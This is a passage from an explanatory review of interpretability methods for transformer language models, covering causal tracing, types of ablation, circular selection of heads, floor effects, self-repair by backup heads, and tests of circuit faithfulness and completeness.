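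The traced location varies between models and prompts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places recall in early MLP layers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA models but in early attention layers in Qwen models, and finds no design feature that explains the difference. Park and Jo also saw early attention contribute in a larger Qwen model, but the MLP layers contributed most. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing put the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These layers are in a similar region of the model, but tracing could not identify a single layer to edit.

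### Components or connections

A circuit can consist of whole components or only of particular connections between them. Suppose a head's output reaches 30 later components and a search method selects one of those connections. A researcher testing the circuit can keep only that connection, or keep the head with all 30.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested 75 circuits from five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, rather than only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Tests of whole components can therefore attribute accuracy to a circuit that actually depends on connections the search had rejected.

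With the finer test, researchers may instead mistake two different sets of connections for two mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted separate circuits for rare and common words. The circuits looked different, but each also worked on the other group of words, and the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The study didn't examine separate token positions or features inside a component, so differences at those levels remain possible.

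### Token position and depth

How important the subject's last token looks, which Meng and colleagues emphasize, depends partly on how researchers measure the outcome. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one, the total effect at its last token was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference. When they used random noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens mattered more by logit difference.

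The position that a researcher corrupts also matters. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the sentence about Mary and John, they missed most of the three main Name Mover heads, which copy the right name to the output. Almost every version of the method found all three when they instead corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence. Each corruption removes different information, so patching traces a different part of the computation.

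An effect at one position may also depend on information from another. In LLaDA, Guo and colleagues found that the restorable information about a fact was almost entirely at the subject's tokens. They then restricted what those tokens could attend to in the first attention layer. The layer kept 84% of its effect when the tokens could attend only to the words for the relation, such as "is located in", and 21% when they could attend only to one another. In a left-to-right model, the subject's tokens can't attend to a relation that comes after them.

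Ablation effects are generally hard to compare across layers, because every later layer can respond to a disturbance in an early layer, while a disturbance in the last layer goes almost directly to the output. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each head of a small four-layer transformer at several stages of training. Midway through training, zeroing a head in the first layer raised the loss by 1.0 to 1.7 nats (units of natural logarithm), compared with 0.1 to 0.14 for heads in the second layer. The first layer may matter more because it reads the input tokens. But zeroing its heads also gives later layers abnormal inputs, and these ablations cannot separate the two explanations.

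Ablation and patching can also make different layers look most important. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) applied both to the heads of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. When head 2 was compared across layers, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching had its largest effect in layer 6. The layer with the largest ablation effect also changed between tasks. Another head in layer 0 focused its attention as narrowly as head 2, but ablating it had almost no effect.

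Mahale (2026) shows in *Explanation Multiplicity* that such choices can change which layers look important. Mahale searched for the circuit behind the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published software, 7,561 of which produced a circuit. The most common result (41.1%) was a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next (28.5%) was a small circuit mainly in late layers. In 57% of randomly chosen pairs, the two analyses disagreed about whether early, middle or late layers dominated. Among pairs with circuits of the same size, 27% disagreed, so circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement but not all. The settings also included the outcome measure and the replacement value, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the ablation target.

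### Choosing and testing targets on the same data

Researchers often ablate every head, pick those with the largest effects, and report how large those effects are. This is circular analysis, because they use the same data to choose the heads and to measure their effects.

Suppose none of 144 heads matters, and the choice of test sentences adds an independent random error to each score, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The five highest scores will still average about 0.22, because the researcher picked them for being high. On new sentences, the same five heads would average about zero.

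Circularity can also come from how researchers design the intervention. Wang and Veitch point out that the first test in their truthfulness experiment used the same activations to choose the heads and to calculate the edit's direction. Heads that were poor at distinguishing true from false answers would therefore have received poorly aimed edits. When every set of heads received the best edit available, the chosen heads lost most of their advantage.

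The usual remedy for random error is to select targets on one part of the data and test them on another. Huang did this with the copying task and added two sets of controls:

1. Split 200 word sequences into a discovery half and a held-out half.
2. Ablate each head alone on the discovery half, and select the five that lower the log-probability of the right word most.
3. Measure the average effect of those five heads on the held-out half.
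4. Draw five heads at random 1,000 times, and calculate their average effect on the same held-out half.
5. Repeat the 1,000 draws with five unselected heads from the same layers as the selected ones.

Comparing heads within layers matters because four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where an arbitrary head might do more damage than average. The results, in nats, were:

| Average effect on held-out data | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
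|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |

An effect of 0.412 nats cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. None of the 1,000 random draws had an effect this large, and neither did any of the layer-matched draws (p = 0.001 in each case, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws). In GPT-2 small, ablating random heads from the same layers did only slightly more damage than ablating random heads from any layer, so depth explains little of the result.

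The 144 heads ranked in almost the same order in both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so chance had little influence on the selection here. That stability may not extend to other inputs, since every sequence had the same format. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's effect can vary greatly from one input to the next, and that small changes in the data can produce very different circuits. Cirillo and colleagues also warn in their survey that a component that seems responsible on one set of inputs may have a negligible effect on another. Randomly splitting one data set only tests whether a result holds for more inputs of the same kind, so testing whether it holds more widely requires differently worded prompts.

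A held-out split also does not remove structured confounds. If Huang had used the mistaken ablation throughout, the slices that did the most damage in the discovery half would probably have done the most damage in the held-out half too, and would have done more damage than randomly chosen slices. The result would have looked well controlled, but Huang would have identified the wrong heads.

### Measures with no room to move

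A held-out test can miss a real effect if the outcome measure can't register it. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of a set of simple additions. Ablation can't lower accuracy on the additions because it is already zero (a floor effect). On the copying examples, where accuracy is near its ceiling, removing a head could cut the probability of the right word from 0.9 to 0.6 without affecting accuracy, because the word would still be the model's first choice. Huang therefore used log-probability, which can change in both cases.

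Probability also has a floor, since it can't fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments on the Mary and John task, corruption left the right name with an average probability of 0.03. A harmful patch could lower it by at most 0.03, too little to stand out from the variation between heads. Measuring probability therefore revealed only one of two heads known to work against the right answer, while measuring the logit difference revealed both.

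Floor effects can make a whole experiment uninformative. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) applied causal tracing to six Pythia models with the Space Needle example. Five of them gave "Seattle" a negligible probability even in the clean run, so there was nothing to restore. Only the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, gave a usable result, and its effect was spread over several layers.

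### Heads for one task or for everything

A large effect on the task of interest may mean only that the ablation damaged the model in general. To test this, Huang measured the effect of ablating the same five heads on the addition problems and subtracted it from the effect on copying. In GPT-2 small the difference was 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random heads. About 8% of the random draws gave a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result. The difference fell to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). Ablating the five heads still affected copying more than ablating either set of controls, but the second run did not support the claim that the heads matter specifically for copying.

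In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, again with p = 0.001, so the selected heads did affect copying much more than addition. But addition is a weak comparison for both models because neither model can add. Ablation can still lower the log-probability of a correct sum, but the drop may reflect a change in how the model predicts numbers in general. A second task that the model performs well would test specificity better.

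*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) provides a clearer case. In a trained transformer that scored 0.843 on a test task, zeroing four selected heads in the first layer reduced the score to 0.151, while zeroing four other heads in that layer left it at 0.847. General language prediction suffered similarly in both cases, with loss rising from 1.706 to 1.823 for the selected heads and 1.802 for the others, so zeroing the selected heads probably did not lower the test score just by disrupting the model. Testing the four heads separately would have understated their importance, because their individual effects add up to only about half of the joint effect.

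### What random controls can't exclude

Control circuits can match the discovered circuits' overall distribution of sizes and still mislead if researchers don't compare circuits of the same size. When Mahale pooled circuits of all sizes, conclusions from the discovered circuits disagreed more often than conclusions from random circuits of matching sizes (73% of pairs against 68%). Within each size, conclusions from the discovered circuits disagreed less often (27% against 42%). Random circuits above 1,000 connections touched every component and always led to the same conclusion, which made the random set look more stable than it was.

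Even ablations of exactly the same size can do different amounts of damage. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used six language models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They scored each weight by its magnitude and by how strongly it affected the loss during training on novels in the three languages. Setting the highest-scoring 1% of weights to zero in every layer and type of component reduced the correlation between predicted and recorded brain activity by 60.32%. As a control, they removed randomly chosen weights.

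The novels and the brain recordings were separate data, so the selection was not circular. The comparison with random removal also makes it less likely that losing any 1% of the weights would have had the same effect. But the targeted removal nearly destroyed the model's ability to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, and 3.8 million is far more than its vocabulary size, so the model did worse than random guessing. Almost any measure taken from such a model would suffer, whether or not the missing weights had a special connection to language in the brain.

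Cui and colleagues acknowledge this, and propose varying how many weights are removed and comparing the selected weights with other sets whose removal harms text prediction equally. Their more selective ablations already give a better comparison. When they removed weights that mattered mainly for one language, the model kept most of its general ability, and its predictions worsened most for native speakers of that language. The three ablations serve as controls for one another, although the damage they do is only roughly equal.

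## What happens when other components are ablated too, or compensate?

GPT-2 small relies on three Name Mover heads to copy the right name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. In 2022, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads copied the name instead. They repeated their search with the Name Movers ablated, picked the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the output, and called them Backup Name Movers. Four of the eight behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the wrong one.

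Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much one-at-a-time ablation misses in this circuit. They set the heads' outputs to zero in a model with an intact logit difference of 2.57:

| Ablated heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Ablating the backups does 0.30 of damage when the Name Movers are intact, and 1.02 (1.30 − 0.28) when the Name Movers are already ablated. Single ablations would therefore understate the importance of both groups. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint effect roughly equals the sum, so the error affects particular heads, as in a structured confound.

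### Direct and total effects

Researchers can detect compensation by comparing a head's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the head's own output adds to the logit difference, with everything else held fixed. The total effect also includes how later components respond to the ablation. A total effect smaller than the direct effect suggests that later components are compensating, because if the ablation only impaired them, the total effect would usually be at least as large.

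In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the three Name Movers directly contributed 2.52 to the logit difference, the eight backups 0.57, and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the researchers ablated the Name Movers, the backups' contribution rose by 1.11 to 1.68, and the other heads' contribution rose by 1.16 to 0.39. The eight documented backups therefore account for only about half of the heads' compensation.

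Some of the rest of the recovery in logit difference probably comes from heads that normally work against the right answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that two such heads attend to the name the model is about to predict and lower its logit. When the Name Movers stop promoting "Mary", these heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so compensation does not require dropout. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the direct effect of every later layer. In their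 main examples, a later attention layer contributed more, while late MLP layers that normally lower the favoured word's logit lowered it less. When they ablated middle layers, these responses together made up for about 70% of what was lost.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the test to individual heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

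self-repair = change in the right word's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Across a million tokens of training text, later components partly repaired the loss of many late heads in Pythia-1B. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss, so no single correction factor could turn a head's total effect into its direct effect.

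Rushing and Nanda thought the error would often be harmless in circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest and would still stand out if their measured effects shrank by a large fraction. The risk is greater for borderline components and for narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete.

### Repair by normalisation

Some repair happens without any other head or neuron responding. Before GPT-2 converts the residual stream into logits, a step called layer normalisation divides the stream by a scale s, which is proportional to the stream's length once its average has been subtracted. Ablating a head that writes in the same direction as the rest of the stream shortens it, so the new scale s′ is smaller. Dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If the ablated head is in the last layer and nothing else can respond, Rushing and Nanda show that

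change in logit = (s/s′ − 1) × original logit + (s/s′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right word's logit is 15 above the average, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio s/s′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss from ablating the head. If the measure were instead a logit difference of 3, the same rescaling would add only 0.06.

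Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and 100% when they replaced it with zero. Across models, they roughly estimated that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They suggest holding the scale fixed during ablation, or avoiding zero ablation, which disturbs the scale most.

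They also found individual neurons that partly cancel what earlier heads write. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The definition above counts this as 0.7 of self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's job. Ahmad and colleagues similarly interpret apparent self-repair as the effect of a fixed counterweight. In that case, the total effect of 0.3 fairly measures the head's net contribution. With a true backup, the same total effect would understate the head's role, because the head does the whole job whenever the model is intact.

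Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain true backups by proposing that each layer improves on the earlier layers' prediction of the next word, so a later head that can copy names does so only if no earlier head already has. As evidence, they report that the backup heads copy names in other kinds of text, and start to copy them on this task when given the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. But heads that attend to the previous token do not seem to have backups, so the explanation cannot cover every head.

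### Less repair in larger models

How far ablation understates a head may depend on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied the Mary and John task in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They ablated the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result into parts:

fall in logit difference = direct effect lost − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

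When the ablation directly lowered the logit difference by 0.5, the three kinds of repair in the smallest model added back about 0.55, so the logit difference ended slightly higher than before the ablation. In the largest model, about 0.38 of the same 0.5 loss reached the output. The smallest model had more suppression to release, since its suppressing heads normally lowered the logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest.

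The large model still had backups. In a separate test, the direct loss was 0.85, but the logit difference fell by only 0.58. When Gupta and colleagues held the main responding heads at their normal outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.88. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in this model, compared with one head in the 1-billion-parameter model. Backups may therefore be harder to find in large models, even though they restore less.

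These results suggest that findings from GPT-2 small could exaggerate the problem for larger models. However, the results come from one task and mostly from one model family with a single training run at each size.

### Interactions among three or more components

Write E(M) = f(∅) − f(M) for the effect of ablating all the components in M. The interaction between two components is then

I(a, b) = E(a, b) − E(a) − E(b)

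This is Kadu and colleagues' test quantity T with the sign reversed. Treating the Name Movers as one unit and the backups as another gives 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The result is positive, so each group matters more once the other is ablated.

For a set T of any size, the interaction is

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) E(A)

where the sum runs over every subset A of T, and |T| and |A| are the numbers of components in the sets. For three components, this gives

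I(a, b, c) = E(a, b, c) − E(a, b) − E(a, c) − E(b, c) + E(a) + E(b) + E(c)

The formula removes whatever single components and smaller groups already explain. For a single component, I is its separate effect. The interactions of all non-empty subsets of M sum to E(M).

Suppose a model scores 3 if at least one of three heads is intact, and 0 if all three are ablated. Ablating one or two of them doesn't change the score, so each head's individual effect and every pairwise interaction is 0, while the three-way interaction is 3. A researcher who ablated the heads only singly and in pairs would conclude that none of them matters. Testing every triple of heads in GPT-2 small would take 487,344 joint ablations, compared with 10,296 for every pair, so larger studies have to estimate interactions from a sample of masks.

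### Ablating a circuit or everything around it

Researchers call a circuit faithful if the model's score stays close to the full model's when they ablate everything outside the circuit. They can also ablate the circuit itself to test whether it is necessary. If components outside the circuit can do the same job, the circuit can be faithful without being necessary.

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the intact model's logit difference of 3.56, a gap of 0.46. A simpler circuit without the backup or suppressing heads had a gap of only 0.1, so it was better when judged by faithfulness alone.

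They therefore added a stricter criterion, completeness, which requires a circuit and the full model to respond alike to further damage. For every subset K of the circuit, the difference

| f(everything outside the circuit, plus K) − f(K) |

should be small. If a model contains two identical circuits in parallel, either one alone is faithful. But when K is the whole of the first circuit, the isolated circuit has nothing left, while the full model still works through the second. The difference is large, which exposes the omission.

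Checking every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons. Wang and colleagues found only small differences when they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads. They then searched step by step for the subset with the largest difference and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact score, so their circuit, one of the most closely studied in a language model, is incomplete.

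In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the same 26 heads. They replaced each ablated head's activations with activations from sentences containing three unrelated names. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and ablating the circuit lowered it by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the circuit alone. The outside heads therefore help when the circuit is intact, but push the model toward the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

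The ranking of individual heads also depends on the state of the other heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the difference in results between ablating a head in a clean run and restoring it in a corrupted run equals the interaction between the head and the paths that bypass it.

Restoring head 9.9, one of the Name Movers, added 2.58, while ablating it subtracted only 0.29, so it ranked first by restoration but twelfth by ablation. Nine heads earlier in the network, which detect the repeated name, showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 by ablation, but only one did by restoration, because their output is useful only when other heads in the circuit are working too.

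Across all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.51. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was only 0.15. When the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that how far the replacement moves the activations limits the interaction, so similar sentence pairs give more consistent rankings. But with swapped names, ablation would rank all four induction heads, which help to detect the repetition, outside the top 26.

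A Name Mover that seems almost dispensable in the full model can become essential in a circuit that leaves out the backups, just as P became essential in the invented four-component network when Q was missing.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, looks for backups by measuring which heads become more important after others are gone. The researcher supplies a primary set S, in this case the three Name Movers. The method then works as follows:

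1. Run the intact model and record the logits of every word in the vocabulary at the final position.
2. Ablate one candidate head u, and record how the logits change.
3. Restore u, ablate all of S together, and record the logits again. These are the new baseline.
4. Ablate u as well as S, and record how the logits change from the new baseline.
5. Subtract the size of the change in step 2 from the size of the change in step 4.
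6. Repeat for the other candidates, and rank them by the result.

With z(M) for the logits when the set M is ablated, the score is

score(u) = size[z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})] − size[z(∅) − z({u})]

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each word weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over the test sentences. Raising every logit equally has a size of zero, which is appropriate because the probabilities stay the same. The method doesn't require correct answers. With 141 candidates, it takes 283 passes over the test sentences in addition to the intact run.

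Subtracting the effect in the intact model matters because some heads are important in both conditions. Proposition 2 of Gong and colleagues' paper shows that the difference between the two signed logit changes equals the sum of all interactions that link u to any part of S. With three primary heads, the sum covers three pairs, three triples and one set of four, so they don't have to be measured separately. Interactions with opposite signs can cancel in the sum.

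### Why scores from the intact model can miss a backup

Gong and colleagues also prove that some scores cannot detect a fully dormant backup. They construct a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with an activation of 1:

logits = base + [q + (1 − q) × b] × w

Here w is a set of logit changes that favours the right answer, and q is 1 when the primary set works and 0 when it is ablated. When q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating b changes nothing and its gradient is zero. The same is true of the irrelevant component n, which does not appear in the formula. Any score based only on a component's activation, gradient and separate ablation effect must therefore be the same for b and n. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so ablating b removes w entirely, while ablating n still changes nothing.

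The proof covers only those three facts about each component separately, so it doesn't rule out every measurement on an intact model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of each head's output rose and fell with that of the Name Movers, and this worked almost as well as their own method. This ranking also requires the researcher to know the primary set.

### How well the method finds the backups

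Gong and colleagues judged each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Separate ablation effect | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the Name Movers | 0.758 |
| Similar activity to the Name Movers | 0.93 |
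| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Only four of the eight backups were among the ranking's first eight heads, so it is less precise at the top than one might expect from 0.941. The labels may be part of the reason. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backups that most resemble Name Movers had about the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were ablated. The effect of another backup, head 10.2, grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when they were ablated. This study used different replacement values from Gong and colleagues, so the results are not directly comparable, but some "backups" may be weaker Name Movers that work all the time.

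The labels could also favour conditional co-ablation, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by ablating the Name Movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second list of five dormant heads using only measurements from the intact model. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 and separate ablation scored 0.444.

To test whether any equally harmful ablation would bring out the same heads, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in damage to the task, overall change to the output, and depth. With these sets as S, the method recovered the backups no better than guessing on new sentences, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40. This is strong evidence that the result depends on which heads are missing, and matching the sets controls for damage more directly than a comparison with unmatched random heads.

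Gong and colleagues then tested whether the selected heads produce the repair. They ablated the Name Movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs so they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when the documented backup heads were held instead and 0.27 when random heads were.

The evidence that the method completes the circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues measured incompleteness by removing the Name Movers from both the full model and the circuit, then comparing how much performance each lost. Adding the method's top eight heads to a circuit without backups cut the difference from 0.47 to 0.24, while adding random heads left it at 0.50. But adding the eight heads with the largest effects after the Name Movers were removed cut it further, to 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A circuit can therefore match the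 full model on this measure for the wrong reasons. The test also removes only one set of heads, whereas Wang and colleagues' criterion covers every subset of the circuit.

In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four heads that help continue repeated sequences, then used the method to choose ten more. In every model, removing these ten did more damage than removing random heads. On average, though, removing heads chosen by a gradient-based score from the intact model did about as much damage (6.86 times that of random heads, compared with 6.70 for the method). The method's large advantage over such scores in GPT-2 small may therefore depend on that model's backups being unusually dormant.

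The method also depends on the primary set the analyst supplies. Supplying only one of the three Name Movers still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three lowered it to 0.74. An analyst studying a new behaviour must find at least one primary component by other means. The Name Movers are easy to find by their direct effects, even though ablating them separately does little. Early components usually have almost no direct effect on the output, so both measures could miss an early component with a good backup.

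### Compensation in a network and recovery after a stroke

A neural network's compensation for an ablated component happens within a single forward pass, without any change to its weights. Only components that receive information from the ablated one can respond, and the compensation disappears when the researcher restores the ablated component. By contrast, people often regain some lost abilities over the weeks and months after a stroke, as swelling goes down and surviving parts of the brain change with practice.

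Both kinds of compensation can make the damaged part look less important than it was. In stroke patients, the size of this error also depends on when researchers test them, because someone tested a year after a stroke may have relearned a skill that the damaged area once supported. A network's response to ablation does not change with time, and researchers can hold the responding heads at their normal outputs to measure what those heads restore. Ablating part of a network and then continuing to train it would be a closer parallel to stroke recovery.

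## Does the type of ablation change the answer?

Ablating a component means putting something in its place, because later layers still need an input. In the experiments on backup heads, Gong and colleagues used zeros and Wang and colleagues used average outputs. The choice of replacement slightly changes what the experiment tests, and some replacements damage the model in ways that have little to do with the information the component carried.

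### Six replacement values

A(x) is a component's activation on input x. The formulas below follow *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024), which introduced the last type of ablation.

| Ablation type | Replacement for A(x) | Implied question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | average of A over the test inputs | What happens if its output no longer varies with the input? |
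| Resample | A(x′), for a random input x′ | What happens if it responds to an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | A(x*), for a matched input x* | What happens if it responds to a version with one key detail changed? |
| Gaussian noise | A(x) + random noise | What happens if its signal becomes unreliable? |
| Optimal | the constant that does the least damage | How well can the model do without its information about the input? |

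Suppose a component outputs 14 when the right answer is Mary and 10 when it is John, and a later layer subtracts 12. Both cases are equally common. On a Mary sentence, the component adds a net 2 to the logit difference between Mary and John. Zero ablation lowers the difference by 14, mean and optimal ablation by 2, and counterfactual ablation by 4. Resample ablation lowers it by 0 or 4, depending on the draw. Noise raises it as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero.

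Only the gap between 14 and 10 carries information about the name. Most of zero ablation's effect comes from removing a constant that the later layer cancels in every normal run. A second component might output 3 for Mary and −3 for John, with no later layer subtracting anything. Zero ablation ranks the first component higher (14 against 3), while mean ablation ranks the second higher (3 against 2). *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value because nothing makes it a neutral state for a component.

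The mean can also be an unnatural value. The first component never outputs 12 in a normal run, so a later neuron that responds only to values near 12 would be inactive in the intact model and active in every mean-ablated run.

### Lost information and false information

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing an activation can hurt the model: deletion, the loss of what the activation carried about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of false information. Spoofing may make later layers process the sentence as if it were a different one, or the inserted value may conflict with the outputs of other components and create a combination that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know how important a component is usually wants to measure only deletion.

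Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with the same constant on every input. To choose the constant, the researcher starts from the component's average output and adjusts it by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. The constant carries no information about any particular input, so deletion is complete, and the fitting reduces spoofing as far as a constant can.

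Zero, mean and resample ablation all do at least as much damage as ablation with the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants. Resample ablation draws its values independently of the input, so its expected damage is an average of the damage done by many constants, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it. The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation or noise, because their replacement values still depend on the input.

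On the Mary and John task, Li and Janson ablated each attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small separately. They compared the types by how similarly they ranked the components and by how much damage they did:

| Ablation type | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of damage from this type (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
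| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the typical component, at least two thirds of the damage from zero, mean or resample ablation was therefore spoofing. If spoofing had inflated every score by the same factor, the ranking of components would not have changed, but the correlation of 0.590 for zero ablation shows that it did. Optimal and counterfactual ablation agree, which is encouraging, though neither is a ground truth for judging the other.

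The type of ablation also affects how good a circuit looks. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections and replaced everything outside them. With optimal constants as the replacements, the error between the best circuit's predictions and the full model's was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. Some of this improvement may come from the fitting itself, because the constants are extra parameters that can be adjusted to match the model's predictions.

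### Noise or a natural substitute

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda tested whether the way researchers corrupt a prompt before restoring parts of it affects the results. Using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, they compared adding random noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When they restored middle MLP layers at the subject's last token, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked with the swap. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

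The two methods also identified different heads in GPT-2 small. When effects were measured by probability, swapping the repeated name identified one Name Mover and three S-Inhibition heads, while noise identified no Name Movers, two S-Inhibition heads and one head that detects duplicate names. Noise also made another duplicate-detecting head look harmful, although that head helps the model on clean prompts.

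Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanism. On clean sentences, 58% of the Name Movers' attention went to the right name. With noise, 26% went to the right name and 21% to the other. That split alone isn't strong evidence, since losing the information about which name is repeated could also cause it. A second test gave stronger evidence. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads, which steer the Name Movers, brought back the whole logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only about half after noise (0.49). The noise had evidently damaged something else the Name Movers depend on.

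On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable substitute exists, but they do not claim that results obtained with noise are illusory.

Li and Janson later repeated causal tracing, replacing the subject's tokens with a fitted constant instead of using noise. They tested the constant on prompts they had not used to fit it. For windows of five attention layers at the last token, the highest recovery was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 1.7% on average with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The contrast between layers was therefore sharper with the constant.

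Even a patch made entirely of natural values can produce an unnatural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for patches that replace some of an activation's entries. Suppose natural activations have two entries and lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Copying the first entry of (0.9, 0) into (0, 0.9) gives (0.9, 0.9), which is 1.27 from the origin. With enough pairs of inputs, patching is certain to produce such unnatural activations.

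Moving activations outside their natural range isn't always harmful, so some researchers check whether it could explain their results. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares two neighbouring token positions in Gemma 3. Steering, patching and noise moved the activations about equally far from normal at both positions, but strongly affected the model's stated confidence at only one. This makes general disruption a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because equal-sized disturbances can do very different amounts of damage at different places, as Kousar and Zia found in image classifiers.

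### Circuit scores that depend on the ablation

Because tests of a circuit usually ablate everything outside it, small differences between ablation types can add up. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, rescored the published circuit for the Mary and John task, which had originally scored 87% under mean ablation. When they ablated whole components, replacing activations with those from other sentences gave reliably lower scores than replacing them with averages. The score also rose with the number of sentences averaged. Ablating individual connections at the circuit's specified token positions gave a median score well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

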